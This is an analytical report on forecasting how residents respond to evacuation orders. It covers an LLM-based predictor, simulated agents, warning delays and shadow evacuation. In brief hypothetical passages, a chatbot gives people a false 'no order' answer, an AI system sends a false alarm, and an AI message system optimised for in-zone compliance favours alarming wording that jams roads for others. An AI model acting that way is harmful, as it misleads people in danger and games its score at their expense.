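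FLARE uses two perceptions from earlier hybrid choice models. *Threat assessment* concerns injury or death, and *risk perception* concerns damage to the person's home or neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues used regression to select the survey questions most closely tied to each of these four outcomes. Combining one threat with one risk gives four reasoning patterns: injury and home, injury and neighbourhood, death and home, and death and neighbourhood.

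To match people with patterns, the researchers ran the language model several times with each pattern on people whose decisions they already knew. For each person, they kept the pattern that most often led to a correct prediction, then trained a classifier to choose a pattern for new people from their survey answers. This method selects patterns for how well they help the model predict decisions, so the chosen pattern may not be how the person reasoned.

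For each new person, the language model writes a threat assessment and then a risk perception, scoring both from 1 to 5 using similar past cases as a guide. It then reasons step by step from these, and from facts such as whether the person was in the area under evacuation orders, to predict whether the person will stay.

FLARE also has a memory of the errors it made during training. For each error, the memory contains the reasoning, the circumstances, the correct answer and the language model's explanation of the mistake. For example, if FLARE wrongly predicted that a man without a car had left, it would retrieve that case when making a prediction about another resident without a car and add it to the prompt. Chen and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, although the underlying language model never changes. The memory seems to help, since removing it from the GPT-4o version cut accuracy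 from 81.6% to 74.0%.

The data came from surveys after three fires.

| Fire | Valid responses | Share who left |
|---|---|---|
| Carr (California, 2018) | 284 or 500 (Chen and colleagues give both) | 89.4% |
| Kincade (California, 2019) | 270 | 81.4% |
| Marshall (Colorado, 2021) | 334 | 54.2% |

The researchers combined the three surveys and held back a fifth of the responses for testing. The Claude version of FLARE correctly predicted the decisions of 89.5% of people, compared with 73.5% for a random forest and 73.2% for a hybrid choice model. However, some respondents were outside the areas under orders, so staying was not always noncompliance. Respondents also answered the surveys five to fifteen months after the fire, describing what they had seen and feared. No emergency manager would have those answers before issuing an order, so FLARE has only reconstructed past decisions so far.

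### How accuracy misleads

Chen and colleagues also trained each model on one fire and tested it on another. A random forest trained on the Marshall Fire predicted that everyone in the Kincade Fire would leave. Its accuracy was 80% because about 80% of people did leave, but it identified none of those who stayed. When trained on Kincade and tested on Marshall, it again predicted that everyone would leave, and its accuracy fell to 54%.

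| Trained on Marshall, tested on Kincade | Accuracy | Share of stayers identified | Share of predicted stayers who did stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 80% | 0% | No stayers predicted |
| FLARE with Claude 3.5 | 77% | 87% | 43% |
| GPT-4o alone | 73% | 23% | 27% |
| Hybrid choice model | 68% | 74% | 35% |
| Logistic regression | 65% | 19% | 16% |

FLARE was less accurate than the random forest on this test but far better at finding the people who stayed. (Chen and colleagues write that FLARE had the higher accuracy in both directions, which their own figures contradict.)

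Even so, FLARE would have misled anyone planning for the total number of people who stay. Its figures are consistent with a test group of 81 people, 15 of whom stayed. FLARE identified 13 of those 15 but predicted that 30 people would stay, so a planner who added up its predictions would have expected 37% to stay when only 19% did. The random forest's implied forecast of 0% was too low by the same amount. FLARE did better when trained on Kincade and tested on Marshall, where it predicted that 46 people in a group of 100 would stay and 39 did.

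GPT-4o alone, without FLARE's additional steps, did badly on the combined data too. Its accuracy of 73.8% was slightly higher than the random forest's, but it correctly identified only 31% of the stayers. Based on the published figures, about 16% of the people in GPT-4o's test stayed, compared with about a third in the random forest's, so the two accuracies aren't comparable. Predicting that everyone would leave would have been about 84% accurate on GPT-4o's test, ten points better than GPT-4o. A current model might do much better, but it would need to beat that baseline too.

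### Simulated residents

Some researchers now use language models to simulate groups of residents. Each simulated person, or agent, has a profile and a memory, observes a virtual town and decides what to do as events unfold. In *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior*, Mendoza, Waldburger and colleagues (2026) object that FLARE reduces evacuation to one yes-or-no decision, when real people pack, fetch a pet and change their minds over hours or days. The criticism is fair, but their own validation scenario had only two agents walking home past a fire.

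An agent's behaviour can also come directly from its instructions. In *An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) simulated a crowd in a plaza with an armed attacker. Agents who had seen the attacker judged the situation dangerous 99.6% of the time, but their prompt included the statement that such a sighting was strong evidence of danger.

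Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026), in *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, simulated Philadelphia during a heatwave in July 2024 and held back a survey of households there to test the agents against. One set of agents acted on general needs such as food and rest. The grounded set also received demographic profiles from census data and daily routines from a national survey of how Americans spend their time. The ungrounded agents spent much of the day on biological needs and hardly worked. During the heatwave, the grounded agents' activities correlated at 0.84 with the household survey, compared with 0.35 for the ungrounded agents.

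But much of a hot day resembles any other day, so an agent can score well by sticking to its routine. Xia and colleagues also measured how much behaviour changed between normal days and the heatwave. The grounded agents captured 46.4% of the observed change and the ungrounded agents 20.6%. If evacuation simulations fall short in the same way, they will show too many residents carrying on as normal. The 46.4% figure shouldn't be applied to evacuations, because people abandon their routine in an evacuation instead of adjusting it as they do in a heatwave.

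For now, simulations may be more useful for rehearsal than for forecasting. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* describes how Li, Das and Shirado (2025) spent 16 months with a university's emergency team and built a simulated graduation ceremony with 13,000 agents. The work influenced volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning, but Li and colleagues say it did not produce forecasts.

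### Making a usable forecast

A forecaster should first specify the instruction, the area and the deadline, because the answer to "Will people evacuate?" depends on all three. The forecaster should then find a simple base rate, such as the average share of people who stayed under the same kind of order for the same hazard. Any more complex model should use only facts available before the order goes out.

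The model should predict what share of households in each area will stay, rather than label individual households. Suppose each of 1,000 households has a 30% chance of staying. A model that predicts the more likely outcome for each household will label all 1,000 as leaving. Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of 300 households staying, which is the number a planner needs. A list of households expected to refuse would be wrong about most of them, and someone could misuse it.

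The forecast also needs a range, preferably based on the model's errors in past emergencies. If its forecasts typically missed by up to 12 points, an estimate of 30% should become 18% to 42%. Assuming that the 1,000 households decide independently would give a range that is much too narrow, with about 270 to 330 staying in 95% of cases. The households share the same weather, order and neighbours, so a forecast that is wrong about one is often wrong about many. In the Pinellas County survey, for example, most people stayed for Helene and then most left for Milton.

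The forecaster finds those errors by leaving out one whole event, training the model on the others and predicting the missing one, then repeating this for each event. Holding back random responses from the same fire makes the test too easy because those people faced the same wind and received the same orders. With a language model, the test event should also be more recent than the model's training data. All three fires in the FLARE study happened years before the models Chen and colleagues used were released, so those models may have learned from news reports how residents responded.

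The next check is calibration, the match between forecast probabilities and what happens. Across the areas where the model predicted that about 30% of people would stay, about 30% should have stayed. Outcomes should also fall within the model's 90% ranges nine times out of ten. FLARE outputs only yes or no, so nobody can check its probabilities this way.

Epidemic forecasting offers an example of such a check. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) used language models to estimate how far people in France would cut their contacts in autumn 2020, then used those estimates to forecast hospital admissions up to four weeks ahead. Their 95% ranges contained the outcome 96.2% of the time, compared with 71.2% to 82.7% for other methods. The test covered only one wave, with 13 weekly starting points, and the language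 models were released years after the events. The forecasts were furthest off when the government introduced a lockdown that they had not assumed. An evacuation forecast has the same weakness, so a forecaster should rerun it whenever officials change the order.

Finally, a model is only worth using if it beats the base rate on events it has not seen. FLARE did this for both the Kincade and Marshall fires. Using the Marshall Fire's rate to predict the Kincade Fire gives a forecast of 46% staying, while FLARE predicted 37% and the true figure was 19%. FLARE was also closer than the base rate when predicting the Marshall Fire from the Kincade Fire.

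For an AI-issued instruction the range should be wider still, since all of these data come from orders that people issued.

### Why errors differ between groups

A forecast can be accurate for a whole population but badly wrong for groups within it. Mao and colleagues ran their epidemic model with pre-pandemic contact patterns, rescaled to fit total hospital admissions. The model overestimated total admissions by only about 2%, but it overestimated admissions of adults under 65 by 24.0% and underestimated those of older people by 10.2%.

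Evacuation models are prone to the same problem because surveys reach some groups much less than others. The Pinellas survey, for example, had far too few Black respondents to estimate how Black residents respond to an order. A model may also lack data on the true cause of a group's behaviour and use a social characteristic in its place, as could easily happen with the late order in West Altadena. A better remedy is to add the missing cause, such as the time of the order or whether a household has a car. Removing ethnicity from the data does not solve the problem, because income, education and address carry much of the same information.

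Language models overestimate how rationally people behave, according to work by Liu and others (2024) that Chen and colleagues cite. FLARE also tended to score people's fear towards the middle of the scale, although the people whose fear decides what they do are often those at either end. Li and colleagues warn that simulated people may reproduce stereotypes, which a planner could easily mistake for local knowledge.

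A forecaster should check the model's errors separately by age, disability, language and access to a car, and give wider ranges for groups with few past records. The direction of an error matters as well as its size. If the model underestimates how many people without cars will stay, officials will send too few buses. If it overestimates how many people in a neighbourhood will refuse to leave, officials may stop trying to reach people who would have gone. Emergency managers don't need a model for some groups. For example, they can phone care homes and ask how many residents will need transport.

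## Forecasting how long people wait before acting

An emergency manager with a forecast that 70% of households will leave still doesn't know whether they will leave in time. People almost always delay between receiving a warning and acting on it, according to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), an American research review. They spend much of that time milling, which means checking the warning and talking it over.

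### Why people check first

The idea comes from the sociology of crowds. Early theorists thought that excitement spread through a crowd like an infection, or that crowds drew together people who already had violent tendencies. Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian developed *emergent norm theory* in response to these views, both of which treated crowds as pathological, according to an EBSCO reference article. They argued that when something unexpected happens and the usual rules give no guidance, people watch and question one another until they settle on what is happening and how to behave. When an office fire alarm rings, for example, people look up, ask whether it is a drill, and leave once a few others have left. Warning researchers have drawn heavily on this theory, according to *What it Takes to Get Passed On*, a study of official messages after the Boston Marathon bombing.

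Mileti and Peek (2000) describe milling as active problem solving, in which a person has to work out what the situation is before acting deliberately. Milling is therefore neither panic nor defiance, and people who are still checking haven't refused the instruction yet. The National Academies review holds that people mill whatever the hazard, the source of the warning or the technology that delivers it, so a forecaster should expect milling after an AI-issued instruction too.

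People can delay acting even when warned of a nuclear threat. In January 2018, an alert sent by mistake told people in Hawaii to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile. Most of the residents who answered a survey had looked for more information instead of sheltering at once, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*.

### The parts of the delay

The time a household takes to reach safety has four parts:

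time to safety = receipt + checking + preparation + travel

The household departs at the end of the third. A message can shorten some parts much more than others.

| Part | What takes the time | What a message can change |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Sleeping, or not looking at the phone | Nothing by its wording; a loud tone, repetition and other channels can help |
| Checking | Finding out whether the warning is real, who it is for and what to do | The most, by answering those questions |
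| Preparation | Packing, refuelling, collecting children and pets | Something, by listing what to take and where children are |
| Travel | Queues and blocked roads | A little, by naming an open route |

People can take longer to receive an alert than officials assume. Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, surveyed residents of Boulder, Colorado, about the September 2013 flood. Just over 15% of residents read the first phone alert when it went out. Just over a third ever read it, some of them more than a day later.

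Preparation often includes getting the family together. The National Academies review reports that people are less likely to act until their immediate family is in one place, and some drive to a school or workplace first. A long radiation warning written by Bean and colleagues tells parents not to go to schools because staff are sheltering the children there. That could spare parents a dangerous journey, but only if the schools have such a plan.

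The parts overlap, since some households pack while they are still deciding. A forecaster also can't add up the slowest times for each part. If 10% of people take over an hour to receive the alert, 10% to check it and 10% to prepare, and these delays are unrelated, only one person in a thousand is that slow at all three. In practice the delays are often related, because someone who lives alone without a car may be slow at several.

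### Whether fuller messages reduce checking

In *Milling and Public Warnings*, Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2018) tested whether putting more information in a phone alert could reduce milling, which is searching for and confirming information before acting. They concluded that longer messages made people less inclined to mill.

The same six researchers give detailed figures in their 2014 project report for the US government. In one laboratory experiment, 155 adults in California each read one of four versions of a warning about a radiation hazard. They then rated how likely they were, before acting, to look for more information about what had happened and about what to do. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from 0 to 10 and counted 9 or 10 as high.

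| Version | High on intended milling | High on understanding and belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard alert, 90 characters | 54% | 33% |
| Reordered alert, 90 characters | 52% | 44% |
| 140 characters | 54% | 43% |
| 1,380 characters | 29% | 80% |

The drop from 54% to 29% is large and unlikely to be due to chance, even with only about 40 people per version. But participants reported what they thought they would do, and nobody timed them. As Bean and colleagues also point out, the longest version gave far more detailed instructions, including which buildings protect best, so length itself may not have caused the drop. Today's American limit of 360 characters falls in an untested range between a length that made no difference and one that made a big difference.

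The researchers also ran online experiments with three hazards, one experiment for each length. The figures below are again the share of people who scored high on intended milling, with a lower cut-off of 7 out of 10.

| Hazard | 90 characters | 140 characters | 1,380 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | 67% | 68% | 51% |
| Gunman in a shopping mall | 53% | 38% | 52% |
| Tsunami | 52% | 46% | 48% |

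The longest message did clearly better than the shortest only for radiation. Comparisons across the columns are rough because each column comes from a separate experiment. Radiation may differ because most people have some idea what to do about a gunman or a tsunami but very little idea what to do about fallout. An emergency manager in one of the team's focus groups similarly expected to act at once on a flash flood alert but to verify a radiation alert first. If so, extra length is most useful for unfamiliar hazards.

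Guidance on what to do mattered most in another experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which 468 people received the long radiation message, either complete or with one element missing. Intended milling was high for 46% of people who saw the complete message and 66% of those whose message lacked the guidance. Removing the hazard or the location raised the figure only to 50%, and removing the source or the time lowered it to 40%, though these smaller changes could easily be chance. It is a little surprising that leaving out the source didn't increase milling.

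Later work has not clearly repeated the effect on milling. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared alerts written in agencies' usual style with alerts built from the Warning Lexicon, a bank of standard phrases for each hazard. The standardized alerts were better understood and more widely believed, and they left people more confident that they could protect themselves. But *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025), a presentation of the same experiment on 973 New Yorkers, reports that the three message types did not differ in how much they led people to seek information about what had happened or what to do. One possible reason is that the Lexicon's template ends by sending readers to a website. Sutton also reports a replication with 1,676 people in five other cities, where the standardized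 alerts again did better overall, but gives no separate result for information seeking.

Sutton, Walpole and colleagues (2026), in *Content Mapping*, removed one element at a time from a wildfire alert and a chemical release alert. The effects of removing an element differed between the two hazards, so officials may not be able to use the radiation result to judge which element matters most in a wildfire alert.

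Only the Boulder survey measured delay in a real emergency. People who had received a message with a web link began avoiding flood areas after 112 minutes on average, compared with 298 minutes for those who had not. The links may not have caused this difference, because they weren't randomly assigned, delays varied enormously within both groups, and people were recalling times from at least nine months earlier. People who understood the alert better also acted sooner, but understanding accounted for less than 2% of the variation in delay. How frightened people felt was unrelated to how long they waited.

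The evidence supports including clear guidance in emergency messages, particularly for unfamiliar hazards. It doesn't show how many minutes a better message saves, so planners should not forecast a shorter wait just because the wording has improved.

### Departure curves

Planners usually estimate how many households will leave and then, as a second step, when they will go, as Fu and Wilmot (2004) describe. Many traffic models use a ready-made curve for the second step. One such curve is the Rayleigh curve:

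F(t) = 1 − exp(−t² ÷ 2s²)

F(t) is the share of departing households that have left t hours after the order. Departures start slowly while people receive and check the message, peak after s hours, and then tail off. The values of s below are only illustrative.

| | s = 2 hours | s = 1.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Half have left after | 2.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% have left after | 4.3 hours | 3.2 hours |
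| Still at home after 3 hours | 32% | 14% |

If a fire arrives three hours after the order, the faster pace more than halves the number of departing households that are still at home. The curve covers only households that eventually leave. Suppose 700 of 1,000 households will leave, with s at 2 hours. After 4.3 hours, 630 have left and 370 are still at home. A rescue team that treated all 370 as refusals would be wrong about the 70 that are about to leave.

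To estimate s from a past evacuation, a forecaster squares each household's delay in hours, averages the squares, halves the result and takes the square root. Delays of 1, 2 and 3 hours give an s of about 1.5. Adding one household that left after 12 hours raises s to about 4.4. On the resulting curve, half of households have left by 5.2 hours, although three of the four actually left within three hours. Because the curve has only one adjustable number, it can't fit both a majority who leave promptly and a few who leave very late.

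Darkness also interrupts the smooth curve of departures over time. Huang (2025) reanalysed the departure times of 1,036 households threatened by Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, accounting for their reluctance to travel at night. An order issued at 9 p.m. may well produce one wave of departures that evening and another after dawn.

Forecasters can replace the fixed curve with a *hazard-based model*. Here "hazard" is a statistical term for the rate at which households still at home leave. Under the Rayleigh curve, that rate is t ÷ s² for every household. When s is 2, it is 25% per hour after one hour and 50% per hour after two. Hasan, Mesa-Arango and Ukkusuri (2011), in *A random parameter hazard based model*, fitted a more flexible version to evacuations before Hurricane Ivan. Their model relates departure times to the characteristics of each household and its surroundings, and lets the same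 factor affect households differently.

Whichever model they use, forecasters have to measure waiting time from the evacuation order, not from the first storm warning. *Community Response to Hurricane Threat* found that the time local officials took to issue an order after a National Hurricane Center watch or warning varied over a range of 85 hours. The pace of departures is also uncertain. If s is between 1.5 and 2.5 hours, 90% of people will have left after 3.2 to 5.4 hours.

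### Chatbots and false images

None of the experiments above tested what happens when people check a warning with a chatbot or see a false AI-made image of the disaster, so what follows is conjecture.

A chatbot could shorten the time people spend checking a warning by answering in one exchange what would otherwise take several phone calls. It could also lengthen that time, particularly if it can't find an order that officials issued five minutes earlier and reports that no evacuation is in force. Neighbours also make mistakes, but their mistakes vary. If thousands of people ask the same chatbot, they may all get the same wrong answer and delay together. Forecasters would then need to allow for a wider range of delays, even if chatbots shortened the average.

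A false image of flames in the next street could make some people leave sooner. After seeing a few fakes, others may distrust real photographs and spend longer looking for confirmation. An agency can prepare for both by publishing each order immediately on an official page, with the time and area in plain text, so that people and chatbots can find it. Researchers could replace some of this guesswork by asking evacuees what they checked, what answer they got and how long checking took.

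### Whether to discourage checking

The practical rule is to assume that people will check a warning before acting, and to give them what they will look for: who is warning them, which places are in danger, by when they must act, why, and exactly what to do. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8.5% of the American alerts studied contained all five. The longer, 360-character alerts were more often complete.

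An official might want to tell people not to check with anyone else before leaving. In a fast fire, a family that spends ten minutes on the phone can lose its only way out, and the people they call may know less than the official does. A relaxed neighbour can also falsely reassure them, which makes it easier to stay.

But checking protects people when the warning is wrong. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* reports that federal investigators found the employee who sent the false Hawaii alert believed the threat was real. An AI system could also mistakenly send millions of people a warning that looks genuine, and recipients who check may be the first to notice the mistake. Telling people not to check could also make a real alert look like a scam. One of Bean and colleagues' participants, shown a radiation warning from the Denver police, already suspected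 that "they got hacked or something".

The false missile alert in Hawaii also shows why waiting for confirmation can be dangerous. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, and a real missile would probably have landed before then. Going indoors takes very little effort, and people can keep checking for information once they are inside. When an action is this easy and reversible, the message should put it first, followed by where to find more information.

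People have more reason to check a warning before evacuating than before following a less disruptive instruction, because evacuation is hard to reverse once they are on the road. When there is no time to spare, officials can ask them to skip other tasks instead. A sample wildfire alert in PreventionWeb's *key elements of effective warnings* reads "Do not delay to pack belongings" and then gives a website for updates, which discourages packing without discouraging people from checking whether the warning is true.

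## Forecasting who will leave without being told to

When an evacuation is ordered, some people outside the area it covers usually leave too. These shadow evacuees can outnumber the people ordered to leave, because far more people usually live around a danger zone than in it. A forecaster has to estimate how many will leave, since their cars may take up road space that people in danger need.

### Three Mile Island

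Researchers first described shadow evacuation after the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Two days later Governor Richard Thornburgh told people within ten miles to stay indoors, then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. He never ordered a general evacuation. That summer Cynthia Flynn ran a telephone survey for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and estimated that about 144,000 people living within 15 miles had left.

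| Distance from the plant | Share who left | People who left |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 miles | 60% | 21,000 |
| 5 to 10 miles | 44% | 56,000 |
| 10 to 15 miles | 32% | 67,000 |

The outermost ring had the lowest evacuation rate but the most evacuees, because it had the most residents. Some accounts of the accident put the total as high as 200,000. Flynn's estimate stops at 15 miles, so the two figures may not conflict if the higher one covers a wider area. Both totals include people who did roughly what the governor wanted, such as parents inside five miles who left with young children who couldn't evacuate alone. The 123,000 people who left from beyond five miles are a clearer case of shadow evacuation.

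Most evacuees in the survey said the situation seemed dangerous and the information confusing, and many wanted to get out before a forced evacuation. They had reason to be confused. *Evacuation Planning in the TMI Accident* (Chenault, Hilbert and Reichlin, 1980) describes how emergency agencies began with a plan to evacuate a five-mile circle with at most 40,000 residents. Two days into the accident, the scientific authorities asked for a ten-mile plan and then a twenty-mile one, which covered 600,000 people. These were only contingency plans, but they made it hard to believe that the danger stopped at five miles. Experts disagreed about the threat, and technical language added to the confusion. When a plant operator reported "failed fuel", meaning damaged fuel rods, the state emergency agency logged it as "failed to fuel".

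County emergency offices could not clear up the confusion. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, people worried by conflicting reports of a hydrogen bubble in the reactor flooded the offices with calls through Saturday night, when useful information from the state had almost stopped arriving.

### Hurricanes Rita and Irma

Hurricane Rita threatened the Texas coast in September 2005, less than a month after Katrina devastated New Orleans. Evacuation traffic around Houston was so heavy that many people gave up and drove home. Researchers have often called the Rita evacuation a shadow evacuation, but NRC's *Enhancing Guidance for Evacuation Time Estimate Studies* (2020) disputes the label. According to the report, so many people left because they remembered Katrina and because the evacuation orders led them to believe they were inside the hazard area.

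How these residents are labeled affects the remedy, though not the traffic. If the officials' description covered them, they were complying with an order that was too broad. If the residents misread the description, a clearer boundary might have kept them at home. The report attributes the smaller shadow evacuation before Hurricane Ike in 2008 to better messages, though memories of the Rita traffic jams may also have kept people at home.

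Phone data shows more exactly who evacuated during Hurricane Irma, which hit Florida in September 2017. In *Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data*, Darzi, Frias-Martinez and colleagues (2021) used night-time phone locations from August to infer where 807,623 users lived. They counted people as evacuated if their phones did not appear within a mile of home during the storm period.

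| Order where they lived | People tracked | Share who left | Share of all evacuees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 567,832 | 33% | 63% |
| Voluntary | 114,392 | 34% | 13% |
| Mandatory | 125,399 | 58% | 24% |

Nearly two-thirds of the evacuees came from areas with no evacuation order. Even if only 10% of people in those areas had left, that would have been about 57,000 evacuees, compared with 73,000 from the mandatory zones. The voluntary orders seem to have made almost no difference, since people who received them left at nearly the same rate as people who received no order.

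These figures count people rather than cars, so the share of traffic may have been different. Evacuees from outside the mandatory zones were also more likely to stay within 20 miles of home (about 43%, compared with 35% of those from inside). The method also counts as evacuees people who were away for some other reason and some whose phones had lost their connection. The method's estimate of the statewide evacuation rate was 37%, compared with 33% in a telephone poll the following month, so the overcount may be modest.

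The table also understates unprompted departures because Darzi and colleagues classified people by the order their area eventually received. Most evacuees whose orders came on 9 or 10 September had left before anyone told them to go.

### Why people outside the zone leave

People often can't tell which side of a boundary they live on. Many Floridians under an evacuation order during Hurricane Ian did not know it, and people outside a zone can think they are in it. Familiar landmarks make boundaries easier to recognize. Around the Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, local authorities used the Pennsylvania Turnpike for part of the emergency planning zone's boundary because residents knew the road, according to *Emergency Preparedness* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. People on both sides of the Turnpike can tell whether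 an order for "everyone north of the Turnpike" applies to them, whereas they would need a map to interpret an order for "Zone 14".

Officials can also disagree in public. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan evacuated people within 12 miles of the plant and later extended the distance to 19 miles. The NRC recommended that American citizens within 50 miles leave. NRC officials later told GAO this was a cautious estimate based on limited and often conflicting information. A resident 30 miles away could reasonably ask why the United States was advising its citizens to leave and Japan was not.

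In a 2008 NRC survey of people living within ten miles of American nuclear plants, about 20% said they would evacuate even if told they didn't need to.

Some people leave because they see others leaving. Areas outside a nuclear planning zone have no sirens, so residents learn of an accident from the news, social media or evacuees driving past. The shadow evacuation, made up of people who leave without being told to, may therefore grow after the ordered one starts.

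Some shadow evacuees judge their risk correctly. In the Eaton fire, those who left West Altadena before its late order escaped the area where almost all the deaths occurred. Among people without an order during Irma, 37% of those living less than 10 metres above sea level left, compared with 28% of those living above 50 metres. This suggests that some people considered flood risk, though elevation also varies with distance from the coast and the storm's path. A family that needs several hours to move a frail relative has good reason to start before the order. If officials later enlarge the zone, people who left early will already be out of it.

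### How American nuclear planning handles it

Nuclear plant operators must estimate how long it would take to evacuate the planning zone, which usually extends about ten miles from the plant. In its 2021 guidance, *Criteria for Development of Evacuation Time Estimate Studies*, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells them to assume that 20% of people living between 10 and 15 miles away will leave too, so that the estimate includes any delay these people cause to those under orders.

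The NRC's 2020 report tested that assumption by simulating individual vehicles around three invented plants with small, medium and large nearby populations. The researchers changed only the share of shadow evacuees. The times below, in hours and minutes, are how long 90% of evacuees took to leave the ten-mile zone.

| Nearby population | No shadow evacuees | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
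| Small | 1:44 | 1:44 | Not run | Not run |
| Medium | 4:56 | 5:00 | 5:11 | 5:13 |
| Large | 4:32 | 4:40 | 4:56 | 5:21 |

At the small site, the evacuation time stayed at 1:44 even when everyone in the outer ring left. The report gives 41 minutes as the largest increase, which is the difference between 20% and 40% shadow evacuation at the large site. Going from no shadow evacuation to 40% added 49 minutes. Site-wide averages also hide longer local delays, such as in the eastern quarter of the large site, where going from 20% to 40% added 55 minutes.

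People closest to the plant, who face most of the early health risk, were delayed much less. At the large site, when shadow evacuees went from none to 40%, getting beyond two miles took two minutes longer and getting beyond five miles took 14 minutes longer. About half of all evacuees had left the ten-mile zone before the extra traffic had any visible effect there.

A separate analysis also put the delay at about 40 minutes for Indian Point, which had the largest nearby population of any American nuclear plant. In a summary of its research, the NRC reports that this was the most the evacuation time rose, from a baseline of 11 hours, if 60% of people outside the zone left. The increase is only 6%, partly because the baseline is so long, but 40 more minutes near a radiation leak matter just as much after 11 hours as after three.

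Engineers reviewing 48 studies of real plants found a similar pattern, according to the 2020 report. Raising the share of shadow evacuees from 20% to 60% had little or no effect on total evacuation time at more than 70% of sites, but it added half an hour or more at seven.

### The critics' case

The 20% figure came partly from the 2008 survey. GAO objected that this survey covered only people inside the ten-mile zone, who receive information about radiation and evacuation every year. People further out receive much less and may react differently. GAO recommended that the NRC find out what these people know and how they would probably respond.

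The NRC disagreed, arguing that its research showed shadow evacuations generally had no significant effect on traffic. That research covered more than 60 large evacuations, but none involved radiation, as The Day's *GAO warns nuclear evacuation could bog down* notes. NIRS's *GAO Report Finds NRC Does Not Understand* (2013), a press release from an anti-nuclear campaign group, argues that in a real accident far more people would leave, and from much further away, than the NRC plans for.

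Three Mile Island gives the critics some support. Of the people between 10 and 15 miles from the plant, 32% left, well above 20%, although they did not all leave within the same few hours. The later simulations address part of GAO's objection by showing how much delay a given share would cause, but they can't show what share to expect.

Their upper limit of 40% for the medium and large sites is also open to question. The NRC researchers reasoned that on a winter weekday about 26% of people are at school, 17% work for government and 8% need help to evacuate, so at least half could not readily join a shadow evacuation. They also found no survey in which more than 40% of people said they would leave. But in the 2008 survey, most parents said they would probably collect their children from school in an emergency, and they could then easily leave the area. The argument about schools and offices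 also mostly does not apply at night or on a weekend.

GAO is right that the NRC's evidence for 20% is weak. The NRC argues more convincingly that the exact share often doesn't matter, because many sites have enough spare road capacity to handle a much larger one.

### When the extra cars slow people in danger

Shadow evacuees delay people under evacuation orders only if both groups use the same roads at the same time and those roads are nearly full. The NRC expects little delay around nuclear plants because, further from the plant, there are more roads to choose from and fewer people leave. In the simulations, both groups leave at the same time, which probably overstates the delay if shadow evacuees wait to see what happens.

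The same 2020 report describes places where evacuees don't gain more routes as they get farther away. Most people evacuating the Florida Keys have only one road out and must drive more than 100 miles to the first available shelter. Westbound traffic from New Orleans has to cross one of two bridges at Baton Rouge, about 80 miles away, and a queue there could stretch back to New Orleans, so planners provided for closing state offices and the university in Baton Rouge to keep local cars off the road. People leaving Galveston have to drive through Houston, so a later plan had coastal residents leave first.

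In the simulations, the delays were worst where an evacuation route passed through a densely populated area just outside the zone. A forecaster should look for these places before considering the regional total.

### Making the forecast

The forecaster should first follow each exit route out to its last serious bottleneck and include everyone who might join it on the way. Using a fixed distance is convenient but can miss many people. *Evacuation destination choices during Hurricane Ian* covered shadow evacuees only within 7.5 km of the ordered zones. That limit would have excluded many of the people who left before Hurricane Irma.

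Next, the forecaster divides this outer area into bands and gives each a range of departure rates from past emergencies of the same kind. Those rates need checking because they may include people who were told to leave. After a train accident at Graniteville, South Carolina, in 2005, officials declared a one-mile evacuation zone, and researchers found that 59% of people living one to two miles away had left. But officials had told more than half of those who left to go, mostly by automated phone call or by knocking on doors, so the shadow evacuation rate was less than 30%.

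The forecaster then estimates how many cars these people will put on particular roads. Suppose 40,000 people live just outside a zone of 10,000, and between 10% and 35% of them may leave. That is 4,000 to 14,000 people, or 2,000 to 7,000 cars at two people per car, the ratio used in the NRC simulations. If 70% of the zone's own residents leave, they put 3,500 cars on its exit road. If a quarter of the cars from outside the zone use the same road, they add 500 to 1,750. The forecaster spreads these totals over time and uses them to calculate the clearance time.

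Planners should run that calculation at several rates to find the one at which people in the zone would no longer get out in time. A rough forecast is good enough if that happens only when 60% of the neighbours leave, but if it happens at 15%, officials need a plan for the extra cars whatever the central estimate is. Once people start moving, live traffic counts can show which end of the range is closer to the actual rate.

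### Judging a message by its effect next door

A message that gets more people out of one zone can also prompt people in the next zone to leave. Suppose a more alarming version of the order raises departures from the zone in the example from 70% to 75%, which gets another 500 people moving. If it also raises departures next door from 20% to 25%, another 2,000 people leave there. The exit road must then carry 250 extra cars from the zone and 250 from outside it. If the road has room, the alarming version may get more people out, but if the road is already full, that version could trap people who would otherwise have escaped.

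Anyone testing the wording of an order should therefore show it to people on both sides of the boundary and record what each group intends to do. This matters particularly for AI-issued instructions, because a system scored only on compliance inside the zone will favour the alarming version. Its score leaves out the harm caused when people outside the zone leave unnecessarily.

People just outside the evacuation zone also need their own message. GAO reports that, according to NRC research, evacuating an area in stages requires clear, direct communication with both evacuees and people near the affected area. A message to those nearby might read, "If you live south of Mill Road, you do not need to leave now. The fire is moving north. We will update you at 6 p.m., or sooner if that changes." It gives the boundary, a reason that people can check and a time for the next update. Unlike a flat promise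 of safety, it also lets officials enlarge the zone later without contradicting themselves. If the danger south of Mill Road is real but small, officials should say so, even if some people then decide to leave. A traffic forecast can't settle the ethical question of whether officials may play down a risk to keep a road clear.

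## Allowing for trust, AI authorship and past false alarms

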